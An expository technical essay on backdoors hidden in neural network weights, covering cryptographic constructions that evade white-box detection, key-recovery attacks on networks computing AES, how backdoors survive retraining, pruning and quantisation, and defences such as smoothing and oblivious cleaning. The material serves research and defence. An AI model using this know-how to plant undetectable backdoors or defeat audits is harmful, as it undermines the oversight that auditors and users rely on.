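The weights gᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Both stay fixed during training, which chooses only the output weights wᵢ. The decision is the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x).

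Snoogle first chooses a secret vector s, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a half-integer, such as −0.5 or 1.5. To reverse a decision, it adds s to the input, which shifts the angle in each cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half-turns and so reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0.1, the neuron outputs cos(36°), or about 0.81. If gᵢ·s = 1.5, adding s changes the angle to 576° and the output to about −0.81. Because every cosine changes sign, their weighted sum does too, whatever the output weights are.

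Plotted on a line, the numbers gᵢ·s would form narrow clusters around the half-integers, while the honest ones would form a smooth bell curve. Goldwasser and colleagues call the clustered distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because its points lie in thin parallel layers. In every direction perpendicular to s, the distribution is normal.

An engineer who doesn't know s would first have to find the right direction. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved in 2021 that finding it is as hard as approximating short vectors in lattices, the problem behind much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. Spectral methods, which look for directions with unusual variance, fail because the layers are too close together to affect the variance noticeably.

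By Theorem 6.3, if these lattice problems are hard, the backdoor is white-box undetectable for any data distribution, even if the bank also has the training data. For any constant c, the secret vector can have as few as d^(1/c) nonzero coordinates, where d is the number of inputs, and a length of 2d^(1/(2c)). With a million inputs and c = 2, activating the backdoor changes 1,000 inputs and moves the application by a distance of about 63. With c = 3, it changes only 100 inputs, but then the engineer only has to solve a lattice problem in 100 dimensions, far fewer than deployed lattice cryptography uses.

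The theorem assumes that the sum is never too close to zero on valid inputs, because the cosines don't reverse perfectly. It also covers only one type of network, with a fixed hidden layer. But the backdoor doesn't require Snoogle to change the training program. Even if Snoogle proved that it had run the agreed program on the agreed data, the network could still contain the backdoor unless the bank also knew where the random numbers came from.

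This backdoor is replicable, since subtracting the original application from the changed one gives s. Anyone who has s can also prove the backdoor exists by computing gᵢ·s for every neuron.

Bogdanov and colleagues report a more serious weakness, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for these networks than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had proved that the backdoor was hidden, but hadn't compared it with what an outsider could do without the key. The theorem remains correct, but the secret vector gives Snoogle less of an advantage than it first seems to.

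### Random ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues use the same approach for a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. The weights have slightly more variance than usual along a secret direction with few nonzero coordinates. If a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is normally distributed around zero, its average output is about 0.4 times the sum's standard deviation. Moving the input along the secret direction therefore increases the hidden layer's average output more than it would without the extra variance, and Snoogle can use this to push up the network's output.

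Detecting the extra variance is an instance of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), a standard problem in statistics. Researchers believe it is hard because an efficient solution would also solve the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Planted clique is a weaker foundation than lattice problems because known algorithms solve it in about n^(log n) time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

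Like the cosine result, this one is white-box undetectable and replicable, and covers only one hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2026 construction that uses sparse PCA on pre-trained image classifiers.

### Hiding from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a different kind of result for deep networks. Their networks must meet three conditions.

- The first layer multiplies the n inputs by a matrix A with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. The entries of A are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and training never changes them.
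- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The trainer's key is a vector z with n entries, each 1 or −1. The trainer constructs A so that Az is almost zero. The first layer then gives almost the same output for x and x + z, and the later layers can't separate them by much. So the network gives nearly equal outputs for two different inputs, which Bogdanov and colleagues call a collision.

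Constructing a row of A takes only one correction to an honest row. Suppose there are four inputs, z = (1, −1, −1, 1), and the honest row is (0.9, 0.3, −1.2, 0.4). Its product with z is 2.2. Subtracting a quarter of this, 0.55, times z gives (0.35, 0.85, −0.65, −0.15), whose product with z is 0. The inputs (3, 5, 2, 7) and (4, 4, 1, 8) differ by z, and the new row gives 2.95 for both. With n inputs, a typical correction changes each weight by only about 1/√n. (The actual algorithm aims for a tiny random product instead of exactly 0.)

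This hardly changes the distribution of A because matrices drawn at random already have collisions. There are 2ⁿ possible vectors z, and when m is much smaller than n, a random matrix almost certainly maps at least one of them very close to zero. The trainer knows where a collision is, but the matrix would probably have had one anyway.

The two distributions differ slightly because the trainer's method is more likely to produce matrices with more suitable vectors. If half of all honest matrices had 9 suitable vectors and half had 11, the method would produce the two kinds 45% and 55% of the time. The main part of the proof shows that the number of suitable vectors varies very little between matrices.

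### What closeness means

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If it is 0.1, a test that flags 5% of honest models can flag at most 15% of backdoored ones, however much computing power it uses. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, for the complete list of weights, the distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Later training steps can't increase the distance, because they are the same for both matrices.

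Unlike the earlier results, this one doesn't depend on an unproven assumption. But the distance isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues give an efficient test that comes close to the bound. The test sums the squares of A's entries. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the average sum is 1,000,000 for matrices without a backdoor and about 999,900 for backdoored ones, with a standard deviation of about 1,400.

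This test is nearly useless to someone who buys one model. But an auditor with about 800 independent models from the same trainer could average their totals, which would make the gap twice the standard deviation of the average. For the cosine backdoor, no polynomial number of models would help, as long as the lattice problems are hard.

### What the key gives

In the same example, an ordinary vector with entries of 1 and −1 changes each first-layer output by about 100, while the key changes it by about 10⁻²⁸. Without the key, the best known efficient method finds a vector that changes the outputs by about 10. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find a nonzero vector of reasonably sized whole numbers that changes every first-layer output by less than a threshold slightly below 1.

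The limits on stretching and shrinking extend this to the whole network. Any two inputs with nearly equal final outputs must also be close after the first layer, so finding such a pair would solve the hard problem for A. Theorem 7 measures the strength of the backdoor as the ratio between two gaps: the largest one that outsiders provably can't get down to, and the one that the key guarantees. This ratio is at least on the order of

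α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1)),

where d is the number of layers, α is the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative inputs, γ limits how unevenly any later layer can stretch different directions, and ε can be any positive number.

For n = 10,000, m = 100, ten layers, α = 0.01 and γ = 1, this is about 10⁷, ignoring constants and the small power of m. Each additional layer divides it by 100, so with 14 layers it falls below 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees an advantage. For larger inputs, if m = √n and the number of layers is the fourth root of n, as in this example, the strength grows exponentially with m.

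These figures also assume very precise weights. Rounding each finished weight to 24 binary digits after the point would leave a change of about two millionths in each first-layer output, instead of 10⁻²⁸. To make the change smaller, the trainer would have to plant the collision directly in the rounded weights.

Ordinary ReLU networks don't meet the conditions, because a ReLU replaces all negative totals with 0, so different inputs can produce the same output. Networks whose later layers get narrower don't meet them either. This rules out the loan classifier. Its only output is yes or no, so it's easy to find two applications that get the same decision.

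The theorem applies to networks that turn images into lists of numbers so that the images can be compared. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a small network of this kind on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Its outputs for an image of a boot and an altered version of that image were much closer to each other than its outputs for two different boots. The researchers call this a proof of concept.

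The key also works differently from the one in the loan example. It makes the network treat x and x + z as nearly the same, but it can't turn a refusal into an approval or make the network confuse any two images the trainer chooses. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a benign use, in which the trainer reveals z to prove that they made the model. Anyone can check the claim by running the model on 0 and on z. But once z is public, everyone can use it, so repeated proofs would need a method that doesn't reveal it.

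### Generality or ordinary weights

| Construction | Networks covered | What the key does | Tests that fail | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | Sets the output | Efficient tests that only send queries | One-way functions |
| Obfuscated branch | Any Lipschitz network, after obfuscation | Sets the output | Efficient tests with all the weights | One-way functions and iO |
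| Random Fourier features | One hidden cosine layer | Reverses the decision | Efficient tests with all the weights | Hard lattice problems |
| Random ReLU | One hidden ReLU layer | Raises the output | Efficient tests with all the weights | Hard sparse PCA |
| Compressing first layer | Deep networks that roughly preserve distances after that layer | Makes two inputs collide | All tests, apart from an advantage of about √(m/n) | None |

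The first two constructions rely on universality. Snoogle can choose almost any trigger and any behaviour, because both are circuits and a network can implement any circuit. Each of the last three relies instead on a mathematical property of one kind of random layer, and its key has one fixed effect. None of these three offers a way to hide an arbitrary program, such as one that checks a date before it acts.

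No single method can hide a backdoor in the unobfuscated weights produced by every training procedure. If a procedure always returns the same weights for the same data, someone with the training data can run it again and compare the results. Hiding a backdoor therefore requires some randomness in the honest model. This randomness comes from the frozen first layer in random-feature models and from the obfuscator in the obfuscated pipeline.

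Present results show that arbitrary computations can be hidden in a network because networks are universal, and that special training distributions make hidden computations undetectable in unobfuscated weights. Nobody has yet proved that an arbitrary computation can be hidden undetectably in the unobfuscated weights of the kind of network that companies train.

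## Whether embedded circuits survive real inputs, noise and further training

The proofs about Snoogle's signature check assume that every input is 0 or 1 and that the bank uses the network without changing it. But a bank can enter any numbers, and it may retrain or compress the network before using it.

### Gates that receive fractions

The ReLU gate for XOR in the section on circuits is correct for all four pairs of bits, but it outputs 1 for the inputs 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.3 for the inputs 0.3 and 0. Another XOR gate, ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), outputs 0 for 0.5 and 0.5. Two networks that embed the same circuit exactly can therefore behave differently between the corners of the cube.

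Real-valued inputs can reveal a secret stored in an embedded circuit. Suppose a single ReLU neuron performs the 64-bit password check from earlier sections. Someone who can only send it bits may need up to 2^64 tries, because every wrong string gives the same answer. Shamir's slides *Deep Neural Cryptography* show that 64 queries are enough if the inputs can be any real numbers. Each query tests one position by setting that input to 64.5 and the other 63 to 0.5. The neuron outputs 33 if the password has a 1 in that position and 0 if it doesn't.

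Forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 stops this attack. The neuron then responds only to inputs very close to the password, and a single query can test at most two passwords.

### Breaking a cipher through its network

The slides accompany a paper by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), also called *Deep Neural Cryptography* and first posted in 2025 as *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*. They study networks that compute a cipher with the secret key stored in the weights. The attacker can't see the weights but can input any real numbers and read the outputs. A network is correct if it outputs the right bits for bit inputs, and secure if real-valued queries reveal nothing about the key that bit queries wouldn't.

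Their main example is AES-128, a standard cipher that uses a 128-bit key to turn 128 bits of plaintext into 128 bits of ciphertext. Apart from XORs, it operates on 8 bits at a time, most importantly through a lookup table called the S-box. Each output bit of the S-box is 1 for 128 of the 256 possible inputs. The natural network for each bit has one neuron for each of these 128 inputs, much like the password neuron, and adds up their outputs. The eight output bits together take 1,024 neurons.

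AES begins by XORing each plaintext bit x with a key bit k. Suppose the network uses the second XOR gate above, and the attacker sends x = 0.01 and then x = −0.01. If k = 0, the gate outputs 0.01 both times, so the two ciphertexts are identical. If k = 1, it outputs 0.99 and then 1.01, and the ciphertext usually changes. In a sample run of the code released with *Deep Neural Cryptography*, the attack recovered all 128 key bits from 512 pairs of inputs, whereas trying every key could take 3.4 × 10^38 attempts.

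Clipping the inputs to the range from 0 to 1 blocks the negative value, but the embedded AES has a second weakness. Suppose each S-box neuron is steep enough to stay at 0 near every corner of the cube except its own. A small change in the S-box's input then changes some output bit unless all eight output bits are 0, which happens only for the input 01010010. The attacker tries all 256 values of a plaintext byte and looks for the one where small changes to the byte leave the ciphertext the same. If that value is 11110000, the key byte is 11110000 XOR 01010010, or 10100010. Doing this for all 16 bytes takes 4,096 pairs of inputs, the same number as in the sample run.

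The number of queries these attacks need grows only in proportion to the key length. Gerault and colleagues report a 100% success rate against full AES-128. Shamir adds that a modified attack works on sigmoid networks, so the problem isn't specific to ReLU networks.

### The repair

Since ReLU networks are continuous, they can't round every real number to 0 or 1. Gerault and colleagues therefore use a three-part method to make the network output 0 wherever rounding is unreliable.

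- A steep ramp replaces each input by 0 if it is below 1/3 and by 1 if it is above 2/3. Between these points the ramp rises from 0 to 1.
- The original network runs on the results, and another ramp keeps each of its outputs between 0 and 1.
- A mask is subtracted from each output, and any negative result becomes 0. Each input contributes to the mask an amount that rises from 0 to 1 between 0 and 1/3, stays at 1 until 2/3, and falls back to 0 at 1.

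If any input lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the mask is at least 1, so every output is 0. If all the inputs are bits, the mask is 0 and the outputs don't change.

| Inputs | First XOR gate | Second XOR gate | Either gate with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3, 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3, 0 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

In the security proof, an attacker can predict the repaired network's answer to any real-valued query by rounding the inputs, querying the resulting bit string and subtracting the mask. The mask depends only on the attacker's own inputs, so the real-valued query reveals nothing about the key that the bit-string query doesn't.

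The repair adds a constant number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. In the released benchmark, it increased encryption time by 2.8% for one block and 0.3% for 10,000 blocks.

The steep ramps also help with noise inside a circuit. In the tree of ReLU XORs for the parity of 64 bits, errors add up. If all the bits should be 0 but each arrives as 0.01, the output is 0.64, which rounds to 1 instead of 0. A ramp after each XOR removes such errors before they accumulate.

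### Proofs that assume bits

A signature check contains no secret key, so a guarantee about the key doesn't protect the check. The risk is that someone could find real numbers that the network accepts as a signature. Ordinary unforgeability doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only bit strings.

The two-layer check from the section on signatures, which reads a transcript of gate outputs, fails on real-valued inputs even though it uses threshold neurons. For inputs between 0 and 1, each detector turns on only when all the entries it reads exactly match one incorrect combination of bits. A forger can therefore enter 0.5 for every gate except the last, and 1 for the last. Every detector then reads at least one 0.5 and stays off, so the network accepts a forged signature.

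Adding a layer of threshold neurons that rounds every input prevents this. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their signature theorem for bit inputs and note that it extends to real numbers, for example by using the sign of each number as a bit, which threshold neurons can compute exactly. ReLU networks can use Gerault and colleagues' repair instead, since anyone who finds real numbers that the repaired check accepts can round them to get a valid signature. Either method restores the guarantee that finding an input that activates the backdoor requires forging a signature.

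Non-replicability can still fail if the network rounds its inputs. A customer can change one entry of a purchased signature from 1 to 0.99 and get a formally new application with the same valid signature. It would be worse if the signature covered only the rounded application, because the customer could then change the loan amount in any way that rounding removes without invalidating the signature. The signature should therefore cover every digit that the host network uses, and the definition of non-replicability should treat two versions of the same signature as the same example.

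The risk also depends on who can give the circuit fractional inputs. A user of a language model sends tokens, each of which becomes a fixed vector, so a circuit that reads those vectors may receive only bits. Someone who has the model file can skip the tokens and feed any numbers into the first layer.

### Further training

A bank might continue training the classifier on its own loan applications to try to disrupt a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that most natural versions of the signature backdoor would survive. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how the error responds to a small change in that weight. The bank's applications don't contain valid signatures, so the last neuron of the signature check is off for all of them. Small changes to the check's weights don't turn that neuron on, so the weights have zero gradients and training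 doesn't change them.

They also prove, more generally, that for every network N of threshold neurons, there is a network N′ that computes the same function and whose gradients are all zero, whatever measure of error the bank uses (Theorem 5.7). N′ has one more layer than N and is about three times as large, because it consists of three copies of N and an output neuron that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in a copy can affect only that copy's answer, and the other two outvote it. The output neuron has three weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, and changing any one of these numbers by less than 1.5 also has no effect.

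The theorem adds little, because threshold neurons already have zero gradients almost everywhere. Their output responds to a small change only if the weighted sum is exactly at the threshold. An AND gate with threshold 2 is exactly at its threshold when both inputs are 1, but lowering the threshold to 1.5 fixes that without any copies. Engineers who train threshold networks usually replace the true gradient with an artificial slope, which the theorem doesn't cover. A bank would also notice that training had no effect.

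The copies add protection against a large change to a single weight, but post-processing often changes many weights at once. If random changes ruined each copy independently with probability 10%, the majority vote would fail only 2.8% of the time. But a change that follows a fixed rule, such as rounding every weight, affects identical copies in the same way, so if one fails, all three do.

The theorem can't be extended to every ReLU network. If the last layer adds its inputs and a bias, changing the bias changes the output by the same amount, so some measures of error have a nonzero gradient. But Snoogle only needs the check to survive further training, and a ReLU check also has zero gradients if the input to its last neuron is well below zero on all the bank's data.

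### Decay, pruning and rounding

Goldwasser and colleagues report no measurements of persistence, but simple calculations show how other kinds of post-processing could break a check.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, even if its gradient is zero. Suppose the password has 32 ones, so the password neuron adds up 32 inputs and has a bias of −31. For the password, the total is 32 − 31 = 1. If the training program shrinks the weights but not the biases, as many do, the neuron stops responding to the password once its weights have shrunk by just over 3%. If each step shrinks them by 0.001%, this takes about 3,200 steps. The check has zero gradient on the bank's data, so training on that data doesn't damage it but doesn't restore its weights either. Snoogle could make the check tolerate more shrinkage, for example by using many small gates instead of one large one.

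In 2018, Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg proposed pruning, which removes neurons that seem unnecessary, as a defence against backdoors. The last neuron of the check is an obvious candidate because it is off for all of the bank's applications. Removing it disables the backdoor without changing any of the bank's answers. Snoogle could redesign this neuron to stay on unless the signature is valid, but its weights would then have nonzero gradients on the bank's data, so further training could change them.

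Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory. Most number formats can represent 1 and −1 exactly, but a layer often uses one scale for all its weights, so these values can still be rounded. Suppose the largest weight in the password neuron's layer is 3. With whole-number levels from −127 to 127, a weight of 1 becomes about 0.992, and the total for the password is still about 0.75. With levels from −7 to 7, the same weight becomes about 0.857 and the total is −3.6, so the neuron never turns on. Snoogle can prevent this by choosing weights that fit the scale, but only if it knows which format the bank will use.

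### Averaging over noise

The bank can also leave the network unchanged and average its answers over many copies of an application, each with different random noise added. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this method, called smoothing. A backdoor that depends on a few exact digits will usually fail on the noisy copies.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each input. For any network h with outputs between −1 and 1, the smoothed network h̃ satisfies

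|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)‖x − y‖.

This holds no matter how maliciously Snoogle designed h. The accuracy guarantee requires the correct function to be L-Lipschitz and the applications to be uniformly distributed over some region. Smoothing then adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where d is the number of inputs. Averaging h over about 106,000 noisy copies of an application estimates the smoothed output to within 0.01 with 99% probability, regardless of the number of inputs.

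Together, the two bounds cover only very small changes. If the correct answer goes from 0 to 1 anywhere on the unit cube, L is at least 1/√d, so the bound on the added error is at least 2σ. Keeping it to 0.1 requires σ ≤ 0.05. The first bound then limits the change in output to 1/4 only for perturbations of length up to about 0.003. So this version of the theorem could cover a backdoor in the last digits of a few inputs, but not one that flips a single bit. But both bounds are worst cases, and the bank can smooth more strongly and measure the resulting accuracy.

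It also has to know roughly how large the backdoor's changes are. If Snoogle knows σ, it can use larger changes or protect the signature with an error-correcting code. For example, it could repeat each signature bit 101 times and have the network take a majority vote. If noise flips 20% of the copies at random, each vote has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. A 512-bit signature would take up 51,712 input bits.

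Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a malicious trainer can also defeat smoothing by corrupting the whole neighbourhood of a chosen application, so that all the noisy copies give the same wrong answer. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the overall accuracy barely changes.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore query the network at points that are each distributed like a random application. If the network is accurate on average, most of its answers at these points will be right. The defender then uses known structure in the correct function to work out the answer for the application of interest.

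This idea goes back to work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 58, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks for 37 + 20 and 58 − 20. The answers are 57 and 38, and a third call adds them to get 95. The chance that at least one of the three calls is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

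A linear function can be corrected in a similar way. Suppose the correct credit score is 0.1 + 0.3x₁ + 0.5x₂, and Snoogle's network gives 0.95 for the application (0.1, 0.1) instead of 0.18. The defender picks two random points on a straight line from this application, say (0.4, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.9), at distances r = 0.5 and r′ = 1. The network's answers there are 0.47 and 0.76. With λ = r/(r − r′) = −1, the corrected score is

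(1 − λ) · 0.47 + λ · 0.76 = 0.94 − 0.76 = 0.18.

The defender repeats this with many pairs and takes the median, so a few corrupted points don't matter. The algorithm favours distant points when it chooses the second point, rather than sampling uniformly on the line, because in many dimensions most of the volume lies far from the application. Each point taken alone is then uniformly distributed over the whole region.

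The distant points also make errors grow. With n inputs, the two points tend to be at nearly the same distance, so λ can be as large as about n. To guarantee a score within 0.1 for 100 inputs, the theorem requires the network to be within 0.00005 of the correct label on at least 99% of applications. The labels must be equally close to a linear function. Snoogle can still choose the answer within the 0.1 margin. A refined method removes this bias if the noise in the true labels is harmless, but it needs labelled examples.

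| Correct labels are close to | What the defender gets | Labelled examples needed | Growth of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | One corrected answer at a time | None | About n |
| A linear function plus harmless noise | One unbiased answer at a time | Some | About n^0.9 |
| A polynomial of degree k | One corrected answer at a time | None | About (nk²)^k |
| A Fourier-heavy function | A whole new model | Some | Only slight |

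The last row concerns functions of bits written as 1 and −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of its inputs, and it is Fourier-heavy if none of the nonzero weights is small. For example, the AND of x₁ and x₂ is −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂. If the network is wrong on less than one input in 576, its errors can't make any of these four terms look absent or any other term look equally important. The defender uses the network only to find which terms are present, then estimates their weights from its own labelled data. The new model is therefore almost independent of any backdoor in the old one.

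This class includes decision trees whose depth is at most log₂ n. Cryptographers believe that learning some of these functions from random examples alone takes more than polynomial time, so having a suspect network can really help. But for 100 inputs, the theorem allows only about three errors per million.

All these methods need only query access, so they work equally well against obfuscated backdoors. The bank can check the network's accuracy with ordinary test data, but it has to trust that the correct labels have the assumed structure. The theorems also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, but real loan applications won't be. A bank whose correct scores are nearly linear in 100 inputs could probably fit its own model from a few hundred past loans.

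No method of this kind can help with every function. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that without assumptions about the distribution of the data, being able to query even an uncorrupted model makes learning no easier in general. They also prove that if the correct labels have no structure, cleaning a suspect model takes about as many labelled examples and queries as learning the function from scratch.

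## Whether training can find an embedded computation

Snoogle already has the circuit to embed, so it doesn't have to learn one. Someone worried about computations that nobody planted needs to know what training can find on its own, which depends on where the algorithm comes from.

| Origin of the computation | Who supplies the algorithm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Written into the weights | Someone who holds the circuit | The signature check, Tracr's compiled programs and nearly every construction in a universality theorem |
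| Induced by chosen data or a chosen starting point | Someone who controls the training data, the initial weights or the random numbers | Backdoors in training randomness, and networks trained on worked solutions |
| Arising in ordinary training | Nobody | The method for modular addition described below |

### Gradient descent as a universal learner

In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) consider training a network to learn an unknown function drawn from a known distribution, such as the parity of a random subset of the input bits. The initial weights may depend on the distribution but not on the function. This rules out the trivial case in which the trainer knows the target function and chooses initial weights that already compute it.

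Their theorem concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each example, or each small batch of examples, to reduce the error on it. If some algorithm learns functions from the distribution in polynomial time with accuracy α, then some network of polynomial size reaches nearly the same accuracy when SGD trains it on one example at a time for a polynomial number of steps. The difference in accuracy goes to zero as the inputs get longer.

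The network contains a small computer that uses some of the network's weights as memory, and a training step can write to this memory. For example, if a network has a single weight w, outputs w, and has error (w − y)² for the label y, the gradient is 2(w − y). With a learning rate of 1/2, the new weight is w − (w − y) = y, so one step copies the label into the weight. The actual construction stores each bit as the sign of a weight. Its learning rate is chosen so that a step multiplies selected weights by −1 if the network's answer was wrong.

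The gates of this computer must not change during training. Abbe and Sandon use an activation function that is flat outside the range from −3/2 to 3/2, and they represent the bits 0 and 1 by −2 and 2. An AND gate adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, which gives −6, −2 or 2. The activation function is flat at all three values, so the gradient is zero and SGD does not change the gate. For each example, the gates compute which memory bits should change and open the paths through which the gradient reaches those bits.

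A correct output produces no gradient, so the network can only store an example that it gets wrong. To avoid learning from a biased sample, the network guesses each label at random during the learning phase and outputs the opposite of its guess. If the guess is right, the output is wrong and the network stores the example with the right label. The guess is right half the time, so the network needs about twice as many examples as the algorithm it imitates.

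To learn a parity, the network collects examples until every possible input is an XOR of stored inputs. For instance, if 110 has label 1 and 011 has label 0, then their XOR, 101, must have label 1 XOR 0 = 1. For 30 bits, this takes about 60 examples and roughly 930 bits of memory.

### Noise, precision and batch size

The result still holds if noise shifts every weight by up to 1/(n²t) at every step, where n is the number of inputs and t is the number of examples. For 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, that limit is 10⁻⁸. Abbe and Sandon achieve this by redesigning the memory so that the network writes each bit only once.

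Abbe and Sandon prove that, for all large enough n, gradient descent fails to learn parities of n bits when each step uses the gradient averaged over all the data. This holds for any polynomial-size network, even with almost 2^(n/10) steps and noise of variance only 2^(−n/10).

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) work out in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* how the batch size b and gradient precision together determine what SGD can learn. They clip gradients to the range from −1 to 1 and round them to multiples of ρ.

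- If bρ < 1/8, SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples.
- If bρ² is large compared with log n, SGD is no more powerful than a statistical-query algorithm, which can only ask for approximate averages over the data. Such algorithms can't learn parities efficiently.

In a batch of b examples, one example changes the average by about 1/b, so coarse rounding can hide its effect. A batch of 1,000 needs 13 bits of precision, and a batch of a million needs 23. With enough precision, the network can count how many examples in a batch begin with a given prefix of bits. It then lengthens the prefix over several batches until only one example matches, and reads off that example.

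These networks differ greatly from the ones engineers train. Abbe and Sandon's first construction needs at least 10^79 memory units, although they note that a different activation function would reduce this to about 1,000. The noise-tolerant version uses a learning rate of about 2 × 10^83. Abbe and Sandon call their choices "in many ways unreasonable" and point out that running the imitated algorithm directly is much more efficient. The constructions of Abbe and colleagues need either a special activation function with five linear pieces or ReLU neurons with some weights frozen.

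Abbe and Sandon also describe a single network that learns from every efficiently learnable distribution, given an upper limit on time and examples. It tries all programs of up to log log n bits, where n is the input length, and keeps the best. When n is a million, these programs have at most four bits, so the guarantee is meaningful only for astronomically long inputs.

The theorem is a result about induced computation because the initial weights already contain the learning program. *Programmatic backdoors* describes a related network with a non-standard architecture, which carries a state from step to step through its weight updates. According to the paper, early transformative AI is very unlikely to be able to construct such a network.

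The theorem still matters for ordinary networks, because it means that any proof that SGD fails on a learnable problem must restrict the architecture, the initial weights, the precision or the batch size. But SGD is "universal" here only for problems that some efficient algorithm can learn. Abbe and colleagues note that if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable function.

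### Why the gradient barely depends on the parity

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, explain why ordinary training has such trouble with parities. Let h be the target, with labels 1 and −1, and let p be the network's output. Write E for the average over all n-bit inputs. For the error ½(p − h)², the gradient with respect to one weight is

E[pD] − E[hD],

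where D measures how p responds to a small change in that weight. Only the second term depends on the target, and it is the correlation between h and D.

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so their correlation is 0. The 2ⁿ parities therefore behave like perpendicular axes in the space of functions on n bits, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

sum of E[hD]² over all parities h = E[D²].

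On average over the parities, E[hD]² is thus only E[D²]/2ⁿ. For any architecture and any setting of the weights, D can correlate strongly with a few parities but not with most of them.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the general version for all the weights together. If G² bounds the average squared size of the output's gradient, the part of the training gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of at most G/2^(n/2). An average over m examples has a sampling error of about G/√m, so this part can be distinguished from the error only once m is around 2ⁿ.

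| Input bits n | Typical signal as a fraction of G | Examples needed for it to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | about 1,000 |
| 30 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | about a billion |
| 64 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 2 × 10^19 |
| 128 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 3 × 10^38 |

They also tested this with a hidden layer of 10n ReLU neurons, which is more than enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as n grew, and at around 30 bits the network still did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. Yet about 60 examples usually determine a parity of 30 bits, as the imitation argument showed, so the gradient was a poor way to find the parity from the examples.

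The difficulty comes from not knowing which parity is the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a parity fixed in advance is not hard, since someone can choose an architecture that suits it. Parities of a few bits can also be learned, because there are fewer candidates. A set of 100 bits has 161,700 subsets of three, which gives a typical signal of about 0.0025, compared with about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for subsets of ten. Abbe and Sandon prove that full gradient descent with polynomial resources and noise can learn the parity of k bits chosen at random from n only if k stays constant as n grows.

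### Functions with a secret key

Parity is still easy for an algorithm that solves linear equations, but a keyed cryptographic function has no such shortcut. A pseudorandom function, for example, takes a secret key and an input, and without the key no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from those of a truly random function. Abbe and Sandon measure how well one randomly chosen target predicts another, and truly random functions score 2⁻ⁿ, the same as random parities.

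For a pseudorandom function, the correlation E[hD] must be negligible for nearly every key. Otherwise, anyone could estimate it from labelled examples and use it to distinguish the function from a random one. As with Klivans and Sherstov's decryption functions, any efficient training procedure that predicted new labels noticeably better than chance would break the cryptography, whether or not it used gradients. Single-example batches, very precise gradients and carefully chosen initial weights therefore don't help, unless the weights already contain the key or the data reveals more than inputs and answers.

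Training can't find a signature check because the check outputs 0 on every ordinary loan application. A network without the check fits the bank's data just as well, so training does not favor a network that has it, even if the function would be easy to learn.

### What intermediate steps change

Training data can include the intermediate steps of a computation as well as its inputs and answers. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies a simple language model in which a weighted sum of all the earlier tokens determines the next one. If the tokens are 0 and 1, each new token is the output of a threshold neuron, so the model can run a circuit of T threshold gates by writing T tokens.

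Learning such a circuit from only its final answers can be as hard as breaking a cipher. But if the training text contains the output of every gate, each gate becomes a separate linear classification problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. Malach concludes that for any program that runs in time T(n), there is a dataset of strings, each of length polynomial in T(n), on which efficient training produces a good approximation to the program.

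To produce that dataset, someone must already have the program and record its intermediate results, so this too is induced computation. The model in the theorem also has separate weights for every token position, and errors add up over the steps. The proof requires an error of at most 0.001% on each token to keep the total error within 1% after 1,000 tokens.

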